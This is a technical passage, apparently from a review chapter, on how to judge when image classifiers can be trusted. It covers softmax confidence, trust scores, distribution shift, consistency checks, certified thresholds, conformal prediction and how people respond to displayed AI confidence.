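A neural network can instead become almost certain of its prediction far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative number and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we move in a straight line from the origin, we eventually enter a region that we never leave. From then on, the lead of the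 top logit grows in proportion to the distance, and the MSP approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction under a very mild condition on the network.

The simplest case is a linear classifier for the two squares, with a logit of 0 for A and x + y − 6 for B, which puts the boundary halfway between the squares. At (5,5), a typical member of B, the margin is 4 and the MSP is 98.2%. At (100,100), the margin is 194 and the MSP differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁴. With temperature scaling, the MSP still approaches 1, but farther from the boundary, because the margin divided by a fixed number still grows.

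Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested random noise images, multiplying them by larger and larger numbers until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still had an MSP above 95%. The network was less confident on real pictures of house numbers, which it wasn't trained on. Its average MSP was 80.0% on those and 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images.

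They also trained networks to give noise images equal probabilities for all classes. For CIFAR-10, the average MSP on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. It fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 pictures, which show different classes in a similar style. Training on noise evidently doesn't make a network less confident about unfamiliar classes when the pictures resemble its training data.

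### Why strange inputs call for a distance

A trust score is a ratio of two distances, so it doesn't show when both are large, as they are for an input far from all the training data. The point (3.05, 3.05), almost halfway between the squares, and the distant point (100, 100) both have a trust score of 1.05. Inputs at a moderate distance are a bigger problem. For (10, 10), with B predicted, the score is 12.73/5.66 = 2.25, which looks reassuring even though the input is 5.66 from the nearest example of B and neighboring examples of B are only 1 apart.

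The absolute distance to the predicted class is large for both (10,10) and (100,100), which shows that they are unlike the training data. This distance needs no extra computation because it is the denominator of the trust score. A developer can judge whether a distance is large by comparing it with the distances of held-out examples of the same class.

The distance can't replace the ratio. A distance cut-off of 4 would reject (10,10) but accept (3.05, 3.05), where the classifier is almost guessing. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates pairs of scores, one for misclassified inputs and one for unseen classes, each with its own cut-off. By its measures, the best pair of cut-offs is never worse than the best single one, because a developer can always set one of the two so low that it rejects nothing. In practice, the developer has to choose both cut-offs before the strange inputs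 arrive, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Distances between network features are also less dependable than distances between points on a plane. Kalita and Singh used 14 networks to measure how well several scores separated CIFAR-10 test pictures from pictures of other classes. One score was the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input is from the class centres, relative to how much the features vary in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.889 on house numbers, where MSP had 0.890, and 0.801 on CIFAR-100 pictures, where MSP had 0.853. A likely reason, which Li and colleagues gave for their dog example, is that a network needn't learn features that distinguish classes it has never had to separate.

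### Benchmarks across kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues tested about a dozen scores on six image datasets. The tests covered familiar classes whose images looked different from the training images, as well as new classes. In the new-class tests, they left out ordinary misclassifications, so the only errors to find were images from new classes. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a vision transformer (lower is better). Error rates differ between rows, so the two scores can be compared only within a row.

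| Training data | Test data | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary test pictures | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | new kinds of a familiar class | 70.0 | 158 |
| Tissue slides | ordinary test slides | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| Tissue slides | slides from another hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
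| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers | digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 pictures | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) did better than the Mahalanobis distance whenever the classes were ones the network had seen in training. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on most of the new classes, but worse when a network trained on CIFAR-100 was given images of house numbers. No published method in the benchmark beat the softmax scores across the whole range of shifts. The benchmark didn't include the trust score, so it provides only indirect evidence of how the trust score would perform.

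Results on ordinary test data can be a poor guide to performance after a shift. On ordinary tissue slides, Monte Carlo dropout, the averaging method described earlier, gave the transformer an AURC of 0.05, slightly better than MSP's 0.09. On slides from another hospital, it gave 304, about five times MSP's 62.5. AURC also counts the classifier's extra mistakes, so we can't attribute the difference to ranking alone. Still, a developer who chose between the two systems using ordinary slides would have picked the one that did worse on the other hospital's slides.

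*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation for why distances add so little to MSP. Shin and Kim argue that training spreads the classes apart in the directions that the last layer uses to compute the logits, so a distance that reflects how well the classes are separated mostly repeats information already in MSP. In one of their experiments, measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP.

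Shin and Kim's own score, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified example of the predicted class, then combines that distance with MSP. Shin and Kim tested CANARY on 385 combinations of a network and a shifted version of ImageNet. It matched or improved on MSP in 382 of them, as measured by a version of AURC, and at worst it lowered AUROC by 0.0002. The gains were largest on unusual real photographs and for networks whose MSP ranked predictions badly, and small where MSP was already good. For two versions of the same network, the average gains were 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC.

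The trust score compares distances between classes, so the same redundancy probably limits what it can add to MSP on images. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 20 directions in their features with the most variation. CANARY's extra information comes from the directions they discarded.

### Moving to another hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They used chest X-rays from one hospital system for training and tested the networks on X-rays from another. In the first system, the networks assigned a random patient with the condition a higher probability than a random patient without it 91–94% of the time. In the second, this fell to 81–86%.

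They also fitted a temperature on 202 images from the original site and applied it at the new one. The average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four cases, for example from 72.1% to 76.4%. This would have happened without a shift too, although they present it as a danger of calibrating before one. All four temperatures were below 1, and with two possible answers, such a temperature raises the confidence of every prediction. The more useful result is that the rescaling barely changed the calibration error at the new site. For one network and condition, it was 18.1 percentage points before and after.

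One of the networks may have learned a shortcut. In 15 of 18 confident, correct detections of a collapsed lung, a map of the regions that most influenced the network highlighted the upper right lung, as it did in all 8 confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it covers few images. But if the network does respond to the location rather than the disease, it will be just as confident when the location is misleading.

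Classes can also become more or less common while looking the same. Kalita and Singh used a set of retinal scans in which drusen, small deposits under the retina, appear in 8% of the training images but 25% of the test images. A frozen ResNet-18 network with a newly trained last layer recognised 12% of the drusen images. The remedy is to add ln(new share / old share) to each class's logit, which for drusen is ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14. Across all their models for this task, the correction raised the share of drusen images recognised from 14% to 53%. The correction requires knowing the new shares, and estimating them without labels worked less well.

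Kalita and Singh cite a large 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues of medical images under realistic shifts, which found that no single score was best across all settings.

### Does a prediction survive small changes?

Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which did worse than MSP on unaltered data, is based on six small changes to each picture: rotating it by 2°, brightening it, raising its contrast, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly and compressing it as a JPEG. The score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the average change in confidence. A picture that keeps its label under five of the six changes, with an average change in confidence of 0.1, scores (0.833 + 0.9)/2 = 0.87.

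The table shows the average AUROC for error detection on unaltered data, over 201 evaluations:

| Models | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| A mixed set of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
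| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

The gap of 0.057 in the first row has a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The results were no better on confident predictions, where a second check would be most useful. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 90%, the share of unchanged labels had an AUROC of 0.508, practically chance, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

Their explanation starts from what it takes to change a label. For the label to flip, a rival's logit has to gain on the winner's by at least the margin. Think of the changes in all the logits as a vector. A vector of a given length closes the gap fastest if it lowers the winner and raises one rival by the same amount, and then it closes √2 times its length. So a flip requires

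margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logits)

The cat picture from earlier has logits of 3, 1 and 0 and a margin of 2, so no change to the logits shorter than 1.41 can flip its label. Lowering the cat logit by 1 and raising the dog logit by 1 is a change of that length, and it produces a tie.

The classifier's output already contains the margin, so the small changes can add information only if they move the logits of wrong predictions differently from those of correct predictions with the same output. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the pictures into ten groups with similar margins. Within these groups, the length of the change detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. The pictures whose labels flip mostly have small margins, so they already ranked low by margin.

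Averaging the probabilities over several versions of a picture worked better than counting flips. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. The two tied on the mixed set of models.

The same inequality can also guarantee stability with little computation. For each picture in an unlabelled sample, the developer computes √2 times the largest change that any of the six alterations causes in the logits. The method certifies a new picture if its margin exceeds about 95% of these values. The chance that a picture is certified and its prediction still flips is then at most 5%, provided that new pictures come from the same source as the sample. The method certified 23% of pictures, and the bound held in all 84 runs. Certification doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct, but 98.9% of the certified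 predictions were correct, against 82.6% of the others. The method certified fewer than 1% of corrupted pictures.

### Noise and attacks

Consistency did help in some cases where the classifier's confidence was distorted. Kalita and Singh tested 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 pictures. Under four kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's, but under blur it was about 0.04 lower. For noisy pictures, the most useful single check was whether blurring them changed the prediction. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes probably depended on the noise.

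This advantage didn't carry over to other shifts. A small model trained to combine consistency with confidence gained 0.13 in AUROC on noisy pictures when it had labelled examples of the same corruption. When it was trained only on other families of corruption, it gained 0.002 on noise and lost 0.046 on blur. It gained 0.067 on noise if its training examples included other kinds of noise. A developer therefore needs to know roughly which corruption to expect and have labelled examples of it.

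The attacks changed each colour value by at most 2 out of 255 to make the network misclassify the picture. The consistency score separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack made the network more confident than it was on clean pictures. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.73 and MSP's to 0.02. The distance the small alterations moved the network's internal features was a better signal than either score, with an AUROC of 0.91 for the weaker attack and 0.89 for the stronger one.

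These attackers didn't know about the detector. Kalita and Singh also tried an attack that looks for pictures whose wrong label stays stable. With a heavy emphasis on stability and changes of up to 8 out of 255, detection fell to 0.05, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction. They conclude that an attacker can rarely both fool the network and escape detection. But with a lighter emphasis on stability, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and the AUROC for detecting them was only 0.67.

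They didn't test the trust score on attacked pictures. If a developer computes the score from the network's late layers, an attack that moves those features towards the wrong class should raise the trust score along with the MSP. A score computed from raw pixels would be harder to exploit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of only 0.43, so its nearest neighbours will usually stay the same. But distances between raw pixels would probably be a poor guide to whether predictions on ordinary pictures are correct.

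### Watching the average score

Jiang and colleagues suggest monitoring trust scores to notice when the data change, but they report no experiment on shifted data. The simplest way is to compare the average score over recent predictions with the average over a reference period. Suppose a classifier gives routine pictures an MSP of 0.99 and difficult ones 0.70, and 20% of its pictures are difficult. The average is 0.932. If the share of difficult pictures doubles, the average falls to 0.874. With 500 pictures in each comparison, random variation in the average is only about 0.005, so a fall of 0.058 is easy to detect. For trust scores, the median or the average logarithm is safer, since near-duplicates of training examples can have enormous scores.

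A fall in average confidence is not enough to determine why the scores changed. A new scanner might lower every score a little without changing any predictions. Average confidence can also stay high while accuracy falls sharply. On the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures in Kalita and Singh, it was 38 percentage points above accuracy. If doctors change the definition of a disease, some predictions become wrong while the pictures and their scores stay the same, so new labels are needed to detect the errors.

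Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that a change in a network's features can be detectable without being harmful. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks only in directions that the last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A statistical test on the features detected the change in all six cases, while a test on the logits detected it in none. The trust score would probably change too if computed from those features, because its distances include the ignored directions.

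They then applied 30 realistic changes to the X-rays, such as blur, rotation and lower resolution. The test on the features raised an alarm 97% of the time, and the test on the logits 52%. The change in average probabilities was the best predictor of how much the squared error of the probabilities would grow. But an average of the losses under other changes better predicted how much of their ability to separate ill from healthy patients the networks would lose. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of decline in performance matters before choosing what to monitor.

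MSP worked well as a general alarm for shifted data in Kalita and Singh's tests. They chose an alarm threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. With shifted and unshifted data weighted equally, the alarm was right 94% of the time with MSP and 72% with the consistency score. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found that the best alarm for retinal photographs was a second classifier trained to tell old pictures from new ones. Training a second classifier takes more work, but it can also detect changes that don't affect the original classifier's confidence.

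MSP can also give a rough estimate of accuracy without new labels. If a classifier is 90% accurate on labelled examples, the developer finds the MSP cut-off that 90% of its predictions on those examples exceed. If only 82% of recent predictions exceed that cut-off, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, these estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for estimates based on average confidence. The method assumes that the share of predictions above the cut-off still matches the accuracy after the data shifts, so an alarm is still a reason to label some recent inputs and measure the accuracy directly. With 200 labelled inputs and an accuracy near 90%, the measured accuracy is usually within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

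## Setting a threshold and acting on it

A developer usually acts on a reliability score by setting a threshold. The system accepts predictions that score above it and passes the rest to a person. A sensible threshold depends on how often predictions with a given score are wrong. The developer has to measure this on held-out labelled examples, because a trust score of 2 or a rank at the 90th percentile can't be converted into an error rate without them.

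### From a score to an error rate

Suppose a developer has 1,000 such examples and groups them by trust score. (The numbers are invented.)

| Trust score | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.2 to 2 | 250 | 225 | 90% | 89% |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 264 | 88% | 89% |
| above 4 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 98% |

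The share of correct predictions dips from 90% to 88% as the trust score rises past 2, probably by chance. Isotonic regression, a common way to turn scores into probabilities, removes such dips by finding the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises. Here it merges the two groups that are out of order. Together they have 489 correct predictions out of 550, so a new prediction with a trust score of 2 has an estimated 89% chance of being right. In practice the method starts from individual predictions, so the developer doesn't have to choose group boundaries.

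The same conversion works for any score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a language model's stated confidence in its answers, fitting the conversion on 40% of the data and testing it on the other 60%.

In the table, a prediction at the 90th percentile of trust scores has a 98% chance of being right, and one at the 60th percentile has an 89% chance. A percentile also depends on the group of predictions it comes from. The reviewer who objected to the word "trust" found it strange that Jiang and colleagues seemed to compute percentiles from the test set. If a hospital recomputed percentiles every day, predictions at the 90th percentile would be less reliable on a day of unusually difficult scans.

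Once we have error rates, we can use costs to set the threshold. Suppose a person's check costs $2 and a wrong label costs $50. If the person never makes mistakes, accepting a prediction is cheaper when its chance of being wrong is below 2/50, or 4%. Only the top group in the table has an error rate that low. If the person would get 10% of these cases wrong, checking prevents fewer errors and the cut-off rises to 14%, so the developer should accept every prediction with a trust score above 1.2.

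At that threshold the developer accepts 750 predictions, of which 65 are wrong, a selective risk of 8.7%. But 550 of the accepted predictions come from the merged groups, where 11% are wrong. Selective risk is an average over all accepted predictions, and those just above a threshold are usually wrong more often than that average.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The 2% error rate in the top group rests on only four errors in 200 predictions, so the true rate could easily be higher. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives an upper limit. If k of m accepted examples are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of m would have exactly a 5% chance of containing k errors or fewer. For 4 errors in 200 it is about 4.5%. When there are no errors, the bound U has a simple formula:

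(1 − U)^m = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Even if the classifier gets every accepted example right, a developer needs at least 59 of them to certify with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. The 95% confidence means that the procedure gives a bound below the true error rate for at most 5% of the samples that could have been drawn.

This holds for a threshold that the developer fixed beforehand. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one has 20 chances of getting a bound that is too low. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of rules tried. The table shows how many accepted examples it then takes to certify a 5% error rate.

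| Rules tried | Examples needed with no errors | Examples needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 93 |
| 10 | 104 | 146 |
| 21 | 118 | 162 |
| 315 | 171 | 220 |

Trying more rules adds little to the requirement, which grows only with the logarithm of their number. The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) keeps the number small with a binary search. It tests the middle threshold, then repeatedly moves to a more lenient one if the bound meets the target and a stricter one if it doesn't. With 1,000 labelled examples, it needs ten tests and allows each a tenth of the permitted chance of failure.

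*Learn then Test* (2021) runs a hypothesis test on each threshold. It assumes that the error rate is above the target and computes the probability of seeing so few errors. If that probability is low enough, the threshold passes, which happens exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound meets the target. The paper's ImageNet example allows a 15% error rate among accepted pictures and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails.

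A developer can also avoid the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test. The strictest threshold must accept at least 59 examples, or the procedure fails at the first step.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses the procedure of picking the lowest threshold that meets the target on the labelled data. The analysis is difficult because selective risk can fall when a user accepts more predictions. In the ten-prediction example, score A's risk fell from 25% to 20% when the user accepted a fifth prediction. The proof works by limiting how much the chosen threshold can depend on any one example. The guarantee holds on average over the samples a developer might have drawn,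 so a hospital that draws one sample and uses one threshold could still have a risk above the target.

### ShiftGuard

Gogulapati used certified thresholds to compare scores in the ShiftGuard experiment of November 2026. The classifier was a ResNet-18 with 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gogulapati trained the network on 45,000 of the 50,000 training pictures and used another 2,000 to choose its best version. The remaining 3,000 were split into three sets of 1,000, one each for building a distance score, fitting combinations of scores and certifying thresholds.

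The distance score measures how far a picture's 512 activations, each standardised, lie from the centre of the predicted class. The centre is the average of the correctly classified examples of that class. A logistic regression combined this distance with maximum softmax probability and entropy, and was fitted on 1,000 pictures, including 76 errors.

Five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes gave 315 rules. The table shows the share of test pictures that each score could accept with a certified error rate of at most 5%.

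| Score | AUROC | Accepted, 250 calibration pictures | Accepted, 500 | Accepted, 1,000 | Errors among those accepted, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Distance to class centre | 0.822 | none | none | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% | 2.21% |

The fifth score, MSP combined with entropy, did about as well as either alone. Adding the distance lowered AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049, from resampling the test pictures). The harm was greatest among the predictions a user would trust most. The top 5,000 contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combination with distance. At 90% coverage, the two rankings had almost the same number of errors, 281 and 286.

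Gogulapati's explanation, which is still untested, is that most MSP values are close to 1 and the small differences between them help put the predictions in the right order. A distance with a similar weight in the sum outweighs those differences. Logistic regression wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it is fitted to give good probabilities. The combination's probabilities were about as good, with an average squared error of 0.0535, against 0.0533 without the distance.

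With 250 calibration pictures, the entropy rule passed because it accepted 178 of them and the classifier's predictions on those were all correct. This took some luck, since the same rule had an error rate of 0.65% on the test set, and at that rate a sample of 178 has only about a 31% chance of containing no errors. One error would have raised the requirement to 220 accepted pictures. A developer with a few hundred labels could easily fail to certify a good score.

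The true error rates were far below the 5% target, partly because the guarantee had to cover all 315 rules. The entropy rule accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration pictures, with 15 errors. Its certified bound was 4.03%, but would have been about 2.7% if it had been the only rule, fixed in advance. A developer who has already chosen a score and a sample size needs to correct for only the 21 thresholds.

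These results come from one network trained once on one dataset. They are also weak evidence about the trust score, because ShiftGuard's distance ignores every class except the predicted one and treats each class as a single cluster. Gogulapati lists the trust score among the distances to test in the same way.

The certificate holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, so a new scanner invalidates it. It also covers only the average error rate across accepted predictions. If 40 of 1,000 accepted predictions are wrong, the 5% target is met, even if 20 of those errors fall on the 60 patients with a rare disease.

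### Giving several labels when the classifier may be overconfident

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels, has the same weakness. Kaur and colleagues point out that a method could include the true label in 90% of its sets by getting it right for the 90% of patients who are easy to diagnose and missing it for all the others. They use MSP and the trust score together to spread the misses more evenly.

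In the standard version, each label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it. For the earlier picture, with probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck, the scores are 0 for cat, 0.844 for dog and 0.958 for truck. The developer computes the true label's score for every calibration example and chooses a cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, the set for this picture contains cat and dog.

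Confident mistakes are the problem, because when a prediction is wrong, the true label's score is at least as large as the MSP. So with a cut-off of 0.9, every wrong prediction with an MSP above 0.9 gets a set that misses the true label.

Kaur and colleagues found that, among wrong predictions, misses become more common as the MSP rises and as the true label falls further down the classifier's ranking. The true label's rank is unknown for a new input, so they use the trust score instead, reasoning that a low score suggests disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The trust score is a rough substitute. Its rank correlation with the true label's rank was −0.53 on ImageNet and between −0.29 and −0.47 on three other datasets.

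The procedure then replaces the single cut-off with one that varies with MSP and trust score:

1. Compute the MSP, the trust score and the true label's score for each calibration example.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the cut-off from powers and products of MSP and trust score up to the fifth degree, 21 terms in all. The fitting penalises a cut-off that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes it towards the level that 90% of the scores stay below.
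3. For a new input, add each possible label's score to the calibration data in turn, refit the formula, and keep the label if its score doesn't exceed the fitted cut-off.

A picture with an MSP of 0.97 and a low trust score can then get a cut-off above 0.97, so it gets a set of several labels. A picture with the same MSP but a high trust score gets a single label.

Kaur and colleagues divided test pictures into ten ranges of MSP and each range into four groups by trust score. They measured coverage in each group, which here means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of predictions accepted. The coverage gap is the average difference between a group's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points. They also computed the gap for groups based on the true label's rank.

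| Dataset | Gap by trust score, before → after | Gap by true rank, before → after | Labels per set, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.35 → 4.37 | 33.12 → 23.66 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| ImageNet, uneven classes | 4.47 → 2.21 | 19.92 → 17.09 | 50.4 → 58.6 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 5.78 → 4.38 | 25.58 → 22.09 | 14.2 → 16.0 |
| Places365, uneven classes | 5.55 → 1.72 | 13.23 → 11.75 | 43.5 → 37.1 |

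The gaps shrank everywhere, though those by true rank stayed large. Kaur and colleagues say that the sets are not significantly larger than before, but this seems inconsistent with the ImageNet result, where they grew fivefold. With a variant of the label score that discourages large sets, ImageNet sets grew only from 3.0 labels to 5.8, and the gaps shrank about as much as with the original score.

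The mathematical guarantee is weaker than they state. They describe a version with separate terms for ranges of MSP and ranges of trust score, and say that its prediction sets contain the true label 90% of the time for every combination of the two. The guarantee holds only for each range taken alone. For example, if MSP and trust score each have a high and a low range, and all four combinations are equally common, the sets could contain the true label 100% of the time when both values are high or both are low, and 80% of the time otherwise. Each range would average 90%, but two of the combinations would fall short. Their experiments also don't include a version that uses MSP alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the trust score.

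The method was also tested on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of photographs of 114 skin conditions with far fewer pictures of dark skin than of light skin. The aim was to spread misses more evenly across skin types without giving the method anyone's skin type. The gap between types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 points, and the share of sets containing the true label in the worst-served group rose from 86% to 87%. With standard errors of about 0.13 and 1 point, both changes could be due to chance. The sets grew from 27 conditions to 30, so a doctor would have to narrow them down a great deal.

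### What people do with a displayed score

A developer can also show the score beside every prediction and let people decide which predictions to rely on. The experiments below displayed confidence levels, not trust scores.

People respond to stated confidence even when it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. When the labels matched the advice (high for right, low for wrong), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by 2 points, because people adopted wrong advice labelled high and rejected right advice labelled low. Every participant saw labels, so the experiment doesn't show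 whether having labels is better than having none.

Smaller distortions also do harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI's average confidence was also 70%, by 7.2 points when it was 80%, and by 6.5 points when it was 60%. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters recognised it, but they came to distrust the AI's correct answers, and joint accuracy did not improve significantly.

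With enough feedback, people can learn what a distorted scale means. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was the most common. The numbers of dots were secretly equal, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
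|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With reversed confidence, 44% of people never properly learned the pattern. For the other distortions, the result is encouraging and suggests that users might learn to read even a trust score, which has no natural scale. But the task was unusually easy to learn from. Someone who used the confidence perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and people got immediate feedback on every answer, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

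### Whether joint accuracy rises

In the puzzle and photograph experiments, people improved on their own first answers. That is easy to do when the AI is more accurate than they are. In a pilot for the puzzle study, people got about 26% right and the simulated AI got 50%. It is harder for a person and an AI together to do better than whichever of them is better alone.

Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and members of the public on 952 questions about factual knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. The AI got 68.9% right, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which could easily be chance. Even a perfect rule would have added only 8.9 percentage points, the share of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong.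 Experts might have done better than members of the public.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was still right more often than people (37.7% versus 28.4%), so low confidence was a poor reason to hand a question over to them. People's accuracy rose to 38.3% after they saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestions didn't significantly improve their accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing users the AI's confidence didn't improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low.

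Better calibration doesn't necessarily help either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reviews one study in which people did better with deliberately skewed confidence and another in which confidence helped equally whether or not it was calibrated. One explanation is that a person may know something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI gives 100 diagnoses, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right. A doctor who knows the patients' histories doubts 20 of them, and only 4 of those are right. The AI's confidence is calibrated over all 100 diagnoses but much too high for the 20 the doctor doubts.

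The opposite problem arises when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. If a shadow on an X-ray puts the odds of a disease at 4 to 1, the chance of disease is 80%. A doctor who sees the shadow and then counts the AI's reading of it as separate evidence arrives at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake and finds that, depending on how much the evidence overlaps and how able the AI is, the pair can do worse than the AI alone or than the person alone. In its simulations, a rule that adjusts how much weight people give the AI recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

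If the person's confidence will be compared with the AI's to decide who should answer, it's safer to record the person's confidence before showing them the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. Once that happens, the two numbers are no longer separate evidence.

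### Telling people that the system has declined to answer

A threshold's certified error rate applies only to the predictions that the system accepts. People decide the rest. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that, in a task with wildlife conservation data, people's accuracy depended on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew that the system had deferred to them. Simulations usually leave out these effects because they assume that people decide as they would without any AI.

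*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians. Each treated simulated patients, based on real hospital cases, whose breathing failure could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI gave a score for each condition. For roughly half the clinicians, it withheld some scores, 89% of which were wrong, and displayed "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so this was a better filter than any real reliability score is likely to be.

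| For the conditions the AI got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinicians shown the wrong score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Clinicians told that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(These figures include a few correct scores that the filter also withheld.) Deferring stopped the AI's mistakes from causing unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. The rise from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) is not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they all had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points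 among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, but the groups also differed in age and profession.

The calculation for setting a threshold should therefore use the error rate of people who know that the system has passed them the case, measured on the kinds of case it passes on. In this experiment that rate was 45%, but a developer who had measured the same clinicians without the AI would have assumed 38%.
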